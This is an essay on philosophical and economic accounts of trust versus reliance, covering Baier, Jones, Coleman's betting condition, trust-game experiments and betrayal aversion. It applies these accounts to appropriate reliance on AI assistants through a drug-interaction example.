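# Trust as an affective attitude or a rational belief, and appropriate reliance on AI assistants

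## What is the difference between trusting and relying?

Trust is the attitude of someone who leaves something that matters in another's care and expects the other to look after it. People trust doctors with their health and friends with their secrets, and they trust a stranger in a foreign city to give them correct directions. Psychologists, sociologists and lawyers studied trust before moral philosophers gave it much attention. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier searched the history of moral philosophy for a general account of trust and found only a few hints. Much of the present debate goes back to the account she sketched there.

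That debate matters to designers and regulators, who want people to rely on AI assistants for tasks they do well and ignore them on the rest. They can publish accuracy figures, penalize failures, or give an assistant a manner that suggests it shares the user's values. The effect of these measures depends partly on what trust is and how it differs from reliance.

### Reliance, and what trust adds

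To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform as needed, which requires neither certainty nor feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the philosopher Richard Holton's view that a person who relies on an event needs only to plan on its happening, and may have real doubts that it will. People also rely on the chairs they sit in, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, though hardly anyone has feelings about a chair.

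Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, and their evidence is how people respond when each fails. Baier observed that failed trust leaves people betrayed, or at least let down, whereas failed reliance leaves them merely disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with an alarm clock. If the clock breaks in the night and its owner misses a flight, the owner may be furious, but the clock hasn't betrayed anyone, and it would be absurd to want an apology from it. If a friend had instead agreed to phone at five and then couldn't be bothered, the owner would have a complaint against the friend, even if a later flight turned up and no harm was done.

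We can rely on people, not only objects, without trusting them. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them. Katherine Hawley, whose work prompted much of the recent discussion, gives a more everyday example. A colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and someone else in the office plans on eating the leftovers. If the colleague eats it all one day, she owes no apology, though she probably would if the two had agreed the day before to share it.

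Philosophers have long disagreed about what trust adds to reliance. Baier's answer was the goodwill of the trustee (whoever or whatever is trusted), Hawley's is a commitment on the trustee's part, and Holton's is the truster's readiness to feel betrayed. On all three accounts, a person can rely on someone without trusting them.

Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust" and imagines shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have no other shop, so they go on buying there. Their behaviour at the till looks the same as before, but they are now suspicious and count on the new security guard to frighten off poisoners.

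*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that people trust and rely for different sorts of reasons, and doubts that trust is a kind of reliance at all. People rely on someone when it is worth their while, but they do not trust someone for that reason. A traveller who finds a single taxi at the rank late at night has an excellent reason to rely on its driver, but the lack of other taxis is no reason to trust the driver. The paper concludes that trust is better understood as a ground for relying on someone. This is a minority position on the definition, but the argument usefully highlights that convenience and a lack of alternatives can increase reliance without changing trust.

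### The parts of trust

Trust is usually described as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a small daughter. Baier preferred a version in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and she pointed out that a trustee can fail by doing too much as well as too little. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. Some philosophers object that the three-part form cannot be the basic one. Paul Faulkner gives the example of an infant, who trusts its mother without having any task in mind. The formula is still worth keeping because using it means specifying what the trustee is trusted to do, which people often leave out when they talk about trusting a person, a profession or a technology.

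Trusting in this sense involves vulnerability. Trust is unnecessary if nothing can go wrong, and a truster who works hard to remove the risk ends up trusting less. Suppose A tells B to take the car straight home after work, then drives behind B the whole way to make sure. A no longer seems to be trusting B. Insuring the car is different, because it reduces the loss without taking away B's freedom to cause it.

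The truster must also count on the trustee's competence. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz describes a nephew, fresh from law school, who begs to represent his uncle or aunt in a difficult court case. Nobody doubts the nephew's devotion, but it is still sensible to hire somebody else. Finally, the truster must count on the trustee's willingness, because an excellent plumber who does not turn up is of no use. Philosophers agree on these requirements but disagree about whether the reasons behind the willingness matter. If they do, a plumber who comes only out of fear of a bad review might be reliable but not trustworthy.

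Trust is an attitude of the truster, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, who must be competent and suitably disposed to do what the truster counts on. Either can exist without the other. People may trust a fraudster who has forged references and not trust an honest newcomer who has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when the truster has good grounds for it, such as good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trustee is trustworthy. If the forgeries were good enough, the fraudster's victims may have had justified trust, but it was not well-grounded.

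More trust is therefore not in itself an improvement. Baier pointed out early on that conspiracy and exploitation also thrive in an atmosphere of trust. A measure that raises trust in an untrustworthy party makes things worse, even if everyone involved feels better.

### Distrust

On the standard view, a person cannot both trust and distrust someone on the same matter, but can do neither. People often overlook this and speak as though anyone who does not trust must distrust. D'Cruz says that he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues when it comes to financial planning, because he has never had evidence about them either way. A person can also return to this middle state after having trusted. Suppose a business partner has been dependable for years, and you then learn that the partner never had a feasible chance to be otherwise. The record is no longer much evidence for trusting the partner,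 but it gives you no reason for distrust.

Distrust is also more than declining to rely on someone. A person may avoid asking a colleague for help because the colleague is plainly overworked, which is no insult. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be odd, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them to do so. Distrusting people means thinking badly of them, so wrongful distrust calls for an apology, while a mistaken guess about someone's habits generally does not.

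Faulkner rejects the idea of a middle state between trust and distrust, at least for the trust that forms the background of a relationship. He argues that people who lose this kind of trust are left with distrust. D'Cruz replies, it seems rightly, that Faulkner's cases concern the loss of trust, so we can learn little from them about people who never had it. A new user of an unfamiliar tool is often in that position.

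### What moves trust?

The main dispute concerns how trust responds to facts. Lahno (2004), in *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*, separates trusting behaviour from the truster's beliefs and feelings, and notes hardly any disagreement about the behaviour but some about whether belief or feeling is more fundamental. On one view, trust follows information and incentives. The truster estimates how reliable the trustee is from their record and what they stand to lose by failing, and trusts them accordingly. Better information should then produce better-placed trust. On the opposing view, trust partly goes beyond the facts. It works more like an emotion, directing attention and affecting how the truster interprets evidence, so that a friend's unexplained absence looks innocent to someone who trusts the friend and suspicious to someone who does not. New information will then change trust less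 than one might hope, because the truster's attitude already determines how they interpret it. Baier (1991), in the pair of lectures *Trust*, described trust as feeling, belief and willingness all at once. That may well be true of ordinary healthy trust, but it does not settle which of them gives way when they conflict.

### Relying on an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% said they used such tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of all adults polled, 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false information from these tools.

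People can rely on an AI assistant, since they already rely on objects such as clocks, but whether anyone can trust one as they would a friend is a hard question. Researchers who study how people use these tools can therefore set a standard for reliance without first settling the philosophical question of trust.

*Appropriate reliance* means following an assistant's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. *Overreliance* is following output that the user should have rejected. *Under-reliance* is rejecting output that the user should have followed, which is also a problem because the user loses good advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreement yet on how to quantify it. They explain that counting accepted answers is not enough, because someone who accepts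 everything from a highly accurate assistant will usually end up with the right answer without ever distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as something people do, whatever they feel. For example, a programmer overrelies by accepting generated code with a security hole. They acknowledge that trust guides the intention to rely, but add that people also rely on AI to save time, lighten their workload, or find out what the system can do. Trust and reliance therefore need not rise and fall together.

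Survey figures are consistent with the idea that people can rely on AI without trusting it, though they cannot prove it. The health-policy group West Health surveyed 5,660 US adults with the pollster Gallup in late 2025 and published the results in *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (2026). Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. In the same group, 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of what they learned, but the published figures do not show how many of that 14% trusted the information. Consulting a source is also a much weaker form of reliance than acting on its answer, and some of the people who distrusted the information may have asked out of curiosity and ignored the reply.

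Suppose someone who takes verapamil for high blood pressure catches Covid, is prescribed the antiviral Paxlovid, and asks an AI assistant whether the two drugs interact. They do, and the combination can lower blood pressure dangerously. When researchers tested ChatGPT in 2023 with 39 questions about medicines, including this one, it answered that there was no interaction (MedCity News, 2023). Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but a user who gets a wrong answer today is in the same position as one who got that answer in 2023.

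Three people might respond to the assistant's answer in different ways. Ana has used the assistant for months and feels at ease with it, but she remembers a warning on the verapamil leaflet, so she doesn't believe the answer and rings a pharmacist. She still feels trust in the assistant, but she hasn't relied on its answer. Ben is wary of chatbots, but he finds this answer careful and well informed, and he believes it. He rings the pharmacist too, because a mistake could put him in hospital. Carl neither likes the assistant nor quite believes it. But it is Sunday night, the pharmacy has closed, and he knows that the antiviral works best when taken early, so he takes both tablets.

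Only Carl has over-relied. If the assistant had instead correctly warned him about the interaction, and he had ignored the warning and taken the tablets, he would have under-relied, and the danger would have been the same. If a pollster had asked the three of them that evening whether they trusted AI with their health, Ana would have been the most likely to say yes.

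## Is trust an estimate of odds and incentives?

When Carl took both tablets, he weighed the benefit of starting treatment early against the chance that the assistant was wrong. One family of theories, which the philosopher Karen Jones named *risk-assessment views*, treats all trust as a judgement of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their defenders hold that we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low. On these views, it doesn't matter what motivates the trustee, provided the motive is strong enough to produce the behaviour.

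The best-known version of this idea comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 defined trust as a level of subjective probability, the truster's own estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that another person will do a particular thing. She makes this estimate before she can check what the other person does, and her own decision depends on it. On this view, trust comes in degrees, and trusting too much is simply a factual mistake that better information could correct.

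### Trust as a bet

People need more than an estimate to decide what to do, and *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) supplied the missing step. In its main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the manager of the Norwegian department at Hambros, a London merchant bank, late one Friday. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired one of the owner's ships and would not release it without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend in the yard would cost the owner at least £20,000. The manager telexed a bank in Amsterdam, which telephoned the yard, and within minutes the ship was free to sail. Nobody had signed anything, so Hambros was relying only on the shipowner's intention to repay and the manager's opinion of the shipowner.

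Coleman argued that the manager faced exactly what a gambler faces, namely how much he could lose, how much he could win, and the chance of winning. Let *p* be the truster's estimate of the chance that the trustee performs, *G* the gain if so, and *L* the loss if not, both compared with not trusting at all. Trusting brings *G* with probability *p* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth

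*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*G* gives Coleman's condition for trusting:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

The left side is the odds that the trustee performs, and the right side is the possible loss relative to the possible gain. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, the odds must be better than three to one, so *p* must be above 0.75. A truster who puts *p* at 0.7 should refuse, even though she thinks the trustee will probably perform. The condition assumes that she neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, and a cautious person would want better odds.

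Coleman insisted that placing trust is the action of putting resources at someone else's disposal. His "placing trust" is therefore close to what philosophers call reliance. Carl would count as having placed trust in the assistant despite his doubts.

*p* is often the hardest of the three quantities to know. The Hambros manager described his decision as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity". Coleman concluded that trusters look for information to move their estimate well above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, news that raises the estimate from 0.76 to 0.95 only makes the truster surer of her decision to trust, while news that lowers it to 0.7 reverses that decision.

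Third parties can make it easier to trust someone. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's baler breaks just before rain, and a second farmer, who has never met him, bales the field for the price of the fuel because a neighbour has asked him to. The second farmer knows too little to judge for himself, so he relies on the neighbour as an adviser. Hambros acted as a guarantor, so it would have to repay the bank in Amsterdam with its own money if the shipowner defaulted, whereas an adviser who gives bad advice loses credibility.

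### What compensation, fines and disclosure change

Coleman's condition is useful for thinking about policy because the usual policy measures affect different parts of it. If a trustee actually performs 60% of the time, and the gain is still 10 and the loss 30, trusting them loses 6 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6).

If the truster receives 20 in compensation for each failure, the loss per failure falls from 30 to 10. The threshold for trusting then drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and trusting gains 2 on average. The trustee still fails four times in ten, but someone else bears most of the loss.

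A fine paid to the state gives the trustee a reason to perform but doesn't change the truster's loss, so the threshold stays the same. If the fine raises *p* to 0.8, the truster again gains 2 on average, but with half as many failures. When the trustee pays the compensation, the payment both reduces the truster's loss and gives the trustee a reason to perform. In experiments, fines and contracts sometimes have side effects that this arithmetic leaves out.

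A fine also helps only if the trustee could do better by trying. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that a bare probability is opaque and that trust rests on a structure of beliefs about the trustee's mind. This matters even to someone who likes the formula, because two builders might both have a *p* of 0.6, one because he is lazy and the other because he never learned the trade. A fine may well improve the first builder's work, but it will do little for the second's, at least until he gets some training.

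Disclosure corrects the truster's estimate without changing the gain, the loss or the trustee's behaviour. Someone who believes that the trustee who performs 60% of the time does so 90% of the time expects to gain 6 on average, but on average loses 6. She should stop trusting him once she learns the true figure, just as someone who underestimates a good trustee should start. On this view, a successful disclosure can lower or raise trust, and a regulator should not prefer one outcome to the other.

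A user can satisfy Coleman's condition and still not rely on an AI assistant appropriately. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the threshold is 0.75, a user who knows only the overall accuracy should accept every answer, including the 20% that are wrong. Compensation can make reliance less appropriate because it lowers the threshold, which makes it sensible for the user to accept more doubtful answers, and more of the answers she accepts will be wrong.

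### Encapsulated interest

Gambetta and Coleman say little about why a trustee should be expected to perform. The political scientist Russell Hardin explained this with what he called *encapsulated interest*. I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously in the matter at hand. The reason, in a passage that InterPARES Trust quotes from his 2002 book, is that "You value the continuation of our relationship", so your interests "encapsulate" mine. Coinciding interests are not enough. For example, an airline pilot wants to land safely as much as the passengers do, but would want to even if none of them ever flew again.

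If trust is an estimate of odds and incentives, it should follow evidence. Furlong, in a paper on trust in economic thought, points out that these calculative accounts assume people attach a probability to any future event and revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

For example, a homeowner with a leaking roof thinks a roofer is equally likely to be someone who wants repeat customers and does 95% of jobs properly, or someone who doesn't care and does half of them properly. Her estimate of the chance of a good job, *p*, is therefore 0.725. If she gains 10 from a good job and loses 30 from a bad one, she should hire only if *p* is above 0.75, so she doesn't. Then she sees a sound roof that the same roofer put on next door. Roofers who want repeat customers produce more sound roofs, so the probability that this roofer is one of them rises from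 0.5 to about 0.66, and *p* rises to 0.79. She hires the roofer. If the job goes wrong, *p* falls to 0.57, and she would need to see three more good jobs before it rose above 0.75 again. Since she has stopped hiring the roofer, she would have to see those jobs elsewhere, and she may never learn that she was unlucky.

Furlong adds that some calculations may be too difficult for people even when they have the information, and that trust then needs a different description. This is a fair worry, but people could still behave roughly as if they had done the calculations, and whether they do is an empirical question.

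### The trust game

Two strangers who will never meet again have no relationship to continue, so they lack Hardin's reason for trusting each other. Each should expect the other to keep any money they are given. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) created this situation in a laboratory in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They called it the investment game, but most people now call it the trust game.

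The first 32 pairs were students at the University of Minnesota. Each player started with $10. The first player chose how much to send to an anonymous partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner chose how much to send back. The pairs played only once, with no contracts or threats, and the procedure hid each person's decision even from the experimenters. A partner who cares only about money will keep everything, and a first player who foresees this will send nothing.

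Only two of the 32 did so. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook page on the experiment, the first players sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent the full $10. Of the 28 partners whose first player had sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, while about four in ten returned more than the first player had sent. First players who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. But on average, the first players as a group ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money.

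Many later experiments have also found that trusters lose money on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) remarks that if people saw trust purely as an investment, they would keep making bad investments. However, a loss in a first game is weak evidence that trust is more than an investment, since the players had no record to go on and may have overestimated their returns.

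Berg and colleagues therefore gave a new group of 28 pairs a summary of what the first group had done. This simple disclosure hardly changed the average amount that first players sent, which rose by 20 cents to $5.36. Half of them now chose $5 or $10, the amounts that had paid off on average before, but the increase was not statistically significant. The partners seem to have reacted more. They returned $6.46 on average, which left the first players $1.10 ahead, but the evidence for that change is weak, as it was significant only at the 10% level. Still, information about how people behave may change the behaviour of trustees as well as the estimates of trusters, a possibility that is easy to miss in Coleman's arithmetic.

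### Better odds from a person than from chance

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked players directly what odds they had in mind, which the trust game does not measure. Each of the 145 participants, all students in the Boston area, played one of three games. In each game, the decision maker could take a sure $10 or a risk that would end in either $15 or $8. The possible gain was $5 and the possible loss $2, so Coleman's condition puts the threshold at two-sevenths, or about 0.29.

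In the first game, a chance device decided the outcome. In the second, a partner chose between giving both players $15 and keeping $22 while leaving the decision maker with $8. The third game also used a chance device, but paid a passive second person what the partner would have earned, to test whether people cared about someone else's winnings.

Decision makers named the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk, and the risky option went ahead only if the true probability was at least that high. They could not change the true probability, so they had nothing to gain from misstating this minimum. On average they asked for 0.37 when playing alone against chance, 0.32 when a passive person also stood to win, and 0.54 when a partner decided the outcome.

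Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a *betrayal cost*, a loss people feel, beyond the money, when someone lets them down. Coleman's condition gives a rough idea of its size. Someone who could gain $5 and demands a probability of 0.54 is acting as though they could lose about $5.90, while someone who demands 0.32 is acting as though they could lose about $2.35. Being cheated out of two dollars therefore seems to have felt about $3.50 worse than losing two dollars to chance.

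Bohnet and Zeckhauser list several other possible explanations. People may dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or profiting from someone else's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that in other experiments, employers pay to punish workers who shirk after receiving a generous wage, which makes much more sense if people resent betrayal than if they only dislike losing control. The reply is reasonable but indirect, because it relies on a different game.

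Later work has mostly supported the finding. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, added 688 participants in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey to the original American sample. They found betrayal aversion in the six countries combined and in four of the six individually. Because an ordinary dislike of losses might explain part of the earlier results, Aimone and Houser (2025), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, varied how the uncertainty about a partner was resolved. They still found a substantial effect of betrayal aversion. But *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) describes two very similar experiments, one run shortly after people had joined randomly assigned groups and the other seven months later, and betrayal aversion appeared only in the first. The effect is probably real, but it varies, so one can't safely add it to every calculation as a constant.

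Where people are averse to betrayal, compensation lowers the threshold for trust by less than Coleman's condition implies. In the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, suppose betrayal itself adds a loss of 10 that no payment can make good. The threshold then starts at 0.8 instead of 0.75, and compensation of 20 lowers it to 0.67 instead of 0.5. Bohnet and colleagues make a similar point about insurance and liability law, which reduce only the material losses from betrayal. They recommend also making betrayal less likely, for example through incentives based on reputation.

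None of these experiments used an AI system as the partner. Users may accept worse odds from an assistant than from a person if they see the assistant as something like a chance device, and may demand better odds if they see it as a partner.

### Trusting out of respect

Betrayal aversion suggests that people trust less than the odds would justify, but a second line of research suggests that they trust more. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe a simpler trust game, in which the first player either keeps $5 or hands it to a stranger. If the player hands it over, it grows to $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps all of it.

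In two studies, the researchers asked players how likely the stranger was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would need before betting $5 on a lottery to win $10. The players put the chance that the stranger would return the money at 45% in the first study and 59% in the second, and on average they required a 62% and a 75% chance of winning the lottery. Only 30% gave the stranger odds as high as those they required from the lottery. Yet 64% handed over the money in the first study and 56% in the second.

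The players also greatly underestimated how many strangers would choose to return the money, which was 79% in the first study and 90% in the second. Many players therefore made the profitable choice even though their own estimate of the odds was against it. Anyone who saw only their choices would have thought they were well informed.

Dunning and colleagues think that people trust strangers largely because they feel they ought to. Refusing suggests that the other person is dishonest, and most of us are reluctant to insult someone who has done nothing wrong. They report that players' sense of what they should do statistically accounts for the trust that the odds don't explain. Players trusted just as often when nobody could see their decision, so a wish to look good does not seem to be the reason.

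A comparison with another game supports this reading. Students played a trust game in which refusing to trust left both players with $5, honoured trust gave them $10 each, and betrayed trust gave the partner $15 and the truster nothing. In the same session, they played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, in which both players choose without knowing the other's choice. In the two studies, 63% and 56% trusted, but only 31% and 36% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The students expected slightly better behaviour from partners in the trust game, which explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When told afterwards that the two situations were nearly the same, many looked puzzled and leafed back through their questionnaires.

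Participants in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study demanded extra-favorable odds before they would trust a partner, while players in other studies trusted even when the odds were poor. The most likely explanation is that the researchers asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants named a probability that would apply to whichever partner they drew, which encouraged them to treat the choice as a gamble. The players in the other studies had to decide whether to trust one particular person. If this is right, the same individual could be betrayal-averse when setting a policy but too polite to follow it when dealing with a particular person.

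This complicates the case for disclosure. Dunning and colleagues point to research on financial advisers who reveal a conflict of interest. Clients who should now be warier can find the advice harder to turn down, because refusing it looks like an accusation. They may therefore estimate the adviser's reliability more accurately but act on that estimate less.

However, Dunning and colleagues stress that people trust more when they expect a return, and that raising players' expectations led them to trust more and earn more. Their results are consistent with estimates and incentives mattering to trust, but count against the claim that trust consists of nothing else.

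### Does the trust game measure trust?

*Reciprocal Motives* raises the possibility that first players in the original experiment sent money out of generosity, because they wanted their partners to have it. One way to check is to compare the trust game with a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot send anything back, so the sender has no return to expect. Ashraf et al. cite two such comparisons, in which only a fairly small part of the money sent seemed to depend on expecting a return. The $5.16 that the Minnesota students sent therefore doesn't measure how much they trusted one another.

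Generosity cannot easily explain the results from the yes-or-no versions of the game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's third game held the second person's winnings constant, and the gap remained. Dunning and colleagues compared an ordinary coin flip with one that could also win $10 for someone else, and found that people were no more willing to bet on the second.

A philosopher might still object that the game doesn't measure trust, since on Hawley's account trust involves relying on someone to meet a commitment, and a partner who keeps the money has broken none. Players don't seem to see it that way. Online respondents who read the instructions thought the trust game was more like doing a favour or helping a friend than like roulette. If betrayal aversion is what Bohnet and Zeckhauser take it to be, many players are also ready to feel betrayed, and Holton thinks that readiness is what trust adds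 to reliance. The game probably does reflect some trust, along with generosity and politeness.

### The employer's reasons

Hardin's account has a different problem, which would remain even if people calculated perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, because he values the relationship and looks after enough of the women's interests to preserve it. The women would disagree if they knew his motive, and the encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.

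Hardin's defenders can reply that his definition concerns a particular matter, so an employee might trust this man to pay her on time without trusting him in anything else. The man's motive is also evidence about what he will do later. An employee who discovered it would have reason to wonder how he would treat her once she married, grew older or complained, and her estimate of *p* ought to fall. Much of what looks like a moral objection to his motive may be a worry about how long the good treatment will last.

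Hardin also did not think that every sufficiently strong incentive produces trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell, 2004) reports Hardin's example of a person holding a gun to someone's head. The gunman can be almost certain that the victim will obey, and that certainty makes trust irrelevant. The charge of confusing trust with reliability is therefore fairer when made against plain risk-assessment views, on which motives make no difference. Coleman could answer that he wanted to know when people put resources in one another's hands, and that the distinction between trust and reliability may not matter for that purpose.

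The replies leave part of the difficulty unresolved. Suppose the employer treats every woman on his staff fairly until she retires, and one of them learns the truth at her leaving party. She has lost nothing she was counting on and has no future conduct of his to predict, but she would still feel that he had wronged her. Hardin can explain why she stayed in the job for thirty years, but not why she now regrets staying. *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (Kirton, 2018) argues on related grounds that purely predictive accounts fail, because trust matters to people in a way that shows in the possibility of betrayal.

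## What does it mean to call trust an affective attitude?

The employee at the leaving party feels wronged even though her employer did everything she had predicted. Baier's 1986 account explains this better than a theory that treats trust as an estimate of probability. Baier held that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, that is, their concern for us or for what we care about, whereas we can merely rely on people because of their habits or fears. The employee had depended on her employer to care about her as a person, and he cared very little.

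Baier also proposed a test for whether a relationship of trust is morally sound. Mackenzie (2020) explains in *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust* that a relationship fails this test, as the employer's does, if it rests on motives that would destroy the trust once the other party knew about them.

Goodwill in Baier's sense can be slight. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoners out, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while that wish doesn't cost him money. Soldiers who raise a white flag trust their enemies not to fire. Baier summed up her first attempt at a definition as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". This acceptance need not be a decision like that of Coleman's banker, since Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denied that people must choose to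 trust or have thoughts of betrayal in mind. Someone who falls asleep on a train trusts the other passengers without first judging whether they are trustworthy.

In her 1991 lectures, Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, into jumping into the deep end of a pool, then fails to catch him. The father pulls him out, and Harold's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she was the more dependable parent, since anyone could have predicted that she would attack whoever endangered her child. Baier concludes that trust is more than confidence in someone's dependability. The story is fiction and proves little about children, but most readers will find Harold's reaction understandable.

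### Jones's definition

Baier thought that trust combined feeling, belief and willingness, but Karen Jones gave feeling the main role. In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), she defined trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in some area of life, together with the expectation that this person will be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that you are counting on her" (quoted in Mackenzie). An affective attitude is a state with the characteristics of an emotion, and in her definition the optimism is the affective part.

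The definition requires optimism about the other person's goodwill, which separates trust from reliance on fear or habit, so shoppers who count on a security guard to scare off poisoners are not trusting the poisoners. It also requires optimism about competence, so an aunt who doubts her devoted nephew's legal skill does not trust him to argue a difficult case in court. She can still trust him with her house keys, because the optimism covers only a particular area.

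The expectation is needed because optimism about goodwill alone can't explain why people sometimes resent being trusted. Suppose an acquaintance from an evening class decides that you are kind and leaves her elderly dog with you for a month. You may well resent this, though hardly because she thinks you are kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people in such cases object to being counted on.

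Jones also noticed that we can think someone reliably benevolent without trusting them. For example, a donor who gives her money wherever it will do the most good might pay a tenant's rent for a year. The tenant is sure of her benevolence, but she would stop tomorrow if she found a needier family, and it makes no difference to her that he has come to count on her. The expectation in Jones's definition explains why he might hesitate to say that he trusts her. Some philosophers instead explain his hesitation by saying that the donor doesn't share the values that matter to him, and they make shared values part of trust itself.

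Bennett, in *Demoralising Trust*, describes Jones's definition as combining an affective part, optimism, with a cognitive part, the expectation that rests on that optimism. Showing that trust involves some thought about the trustee therefore isn't enough to refute Jones.

### How an attitude differs from a belief

Jones relied on theories that liken emotions to perception, in that an emotion presents the world from a certain angle and makes some of its features stand out. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa called emotions "determinate patterns of salience among objects of attention, lines of inquiry, and inferential strategies". In Mackenzie's example, people who are angry with someone notice a rude remark and overlook the apology that came after it.

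According to Jones, trust and distrust work in the same way, and they affect how we see our vulnerability to other people. Someone who lends a car to a trusted friend knows that the friend could crash it, but doesn't dwell on the thought. A lender who distrusts the borrower finds the same thought hard to put aside, even if a crash is no more likely.

This affects what a truster looks into, because people seldom investigate a risk that doesn't occur to them. It also affects how they interpret what they do notice, since most behaviour has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. Finally, it limits the conclusions they draw. Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". She adds that this leaves trusters open to being fooled.

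An emotion can also persist when it conflicts with a belief. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe and still feel afraid, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. If trust is like this, people can trust someone they believe to be unreliable, as Ana still felt trust in her assistant when she rang the pharmacist. This is not always a fault. Jones points out in the abstract of a 2003 paper listed on PhilPeople that emotions sometimes alert us to real reasons our considered judgement has missed. A patient who feels uneasy about a surgeon with excellent results may have noticed something she can't yet put into words.

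Beliefs also direct attention, so the contrast with belief is less sharp than it first looks. A detective who believes that the butler did it will search the pantry first and may misread what he finds there, without having any feelings about the butler. The fact that trust leads people to read evidence selectively is therefore not enough to show that it is an emotion. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, admitted that she had once taken belief to be the easy side of the contrast, but became less sure what a belief was as she thought more about emotions.

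### The accused friend

Suppose £600 in ticket money has disappeared from a choir's locked cupboard. Helen, the treasurer, has a key. That week she paid a plumber in cash, and when the chairman asked her about the money, she blushed and went home early. Martin, Joan and Keith all know these facts. Martin has been Helen's friend for twenty years and trusts her. Joan joined the choir last month and has no opinion of her. Keith has distrusted Helen since they quarrelled over the Christmas concert.

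Martin immediately thinks of the cupboard's flimsy lock and asks who else has a key. He hardly thinks about the plumber. He supposes that Helen blushed because the question hurt her, and it doesn't occur to him to check last year's accounts. Keith thinks of the plumber first. He takes the blush as a sign of guilt, remembers that Helen once forgot to pay for her tea, and wants to see last year's accounts. Joan gives some weight to the plumber and the blush, but she also wants to know who else has a key.

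The three can reach different conclusions about Helen even if they start with the same estimate of her honesty, so a defender of the risk-assessment view can't assume that their starting estimates differed. If all three start with a 10% chance that she took the money, the odds are 1 to 9. Joan thinks the cash payment is three times as likely if Helen is guilty as if she is innocent, and the blush twice as likely. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by both figures and gets 6 to 9, or 40%. Martin overlooks the payment and thinks the blush is equally likely either way, so he stays at 10%. Keith agrees with Joan about the payment but thinks the blush is four times as likely if Helen is guilty, so he gets 12 to 9, or 57%.

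None of them has miscalculated. If Jones is right, the attitude has its effect earlier, by determining which facts they consider and how much weight they give each one.

Another old friend of Helen's started at 1% because of Helen's long record of honesty, but she reads the new facts as Joan does and ends at about 6%. She and Martin both think Helen is probably innocent, and they look equally loyal to the rest of the choir. But her estimate has risen almost sixfold, while Martin's hasn't moved. If a third awkward fact turned up, she would be more likely than Martin to change her mind.

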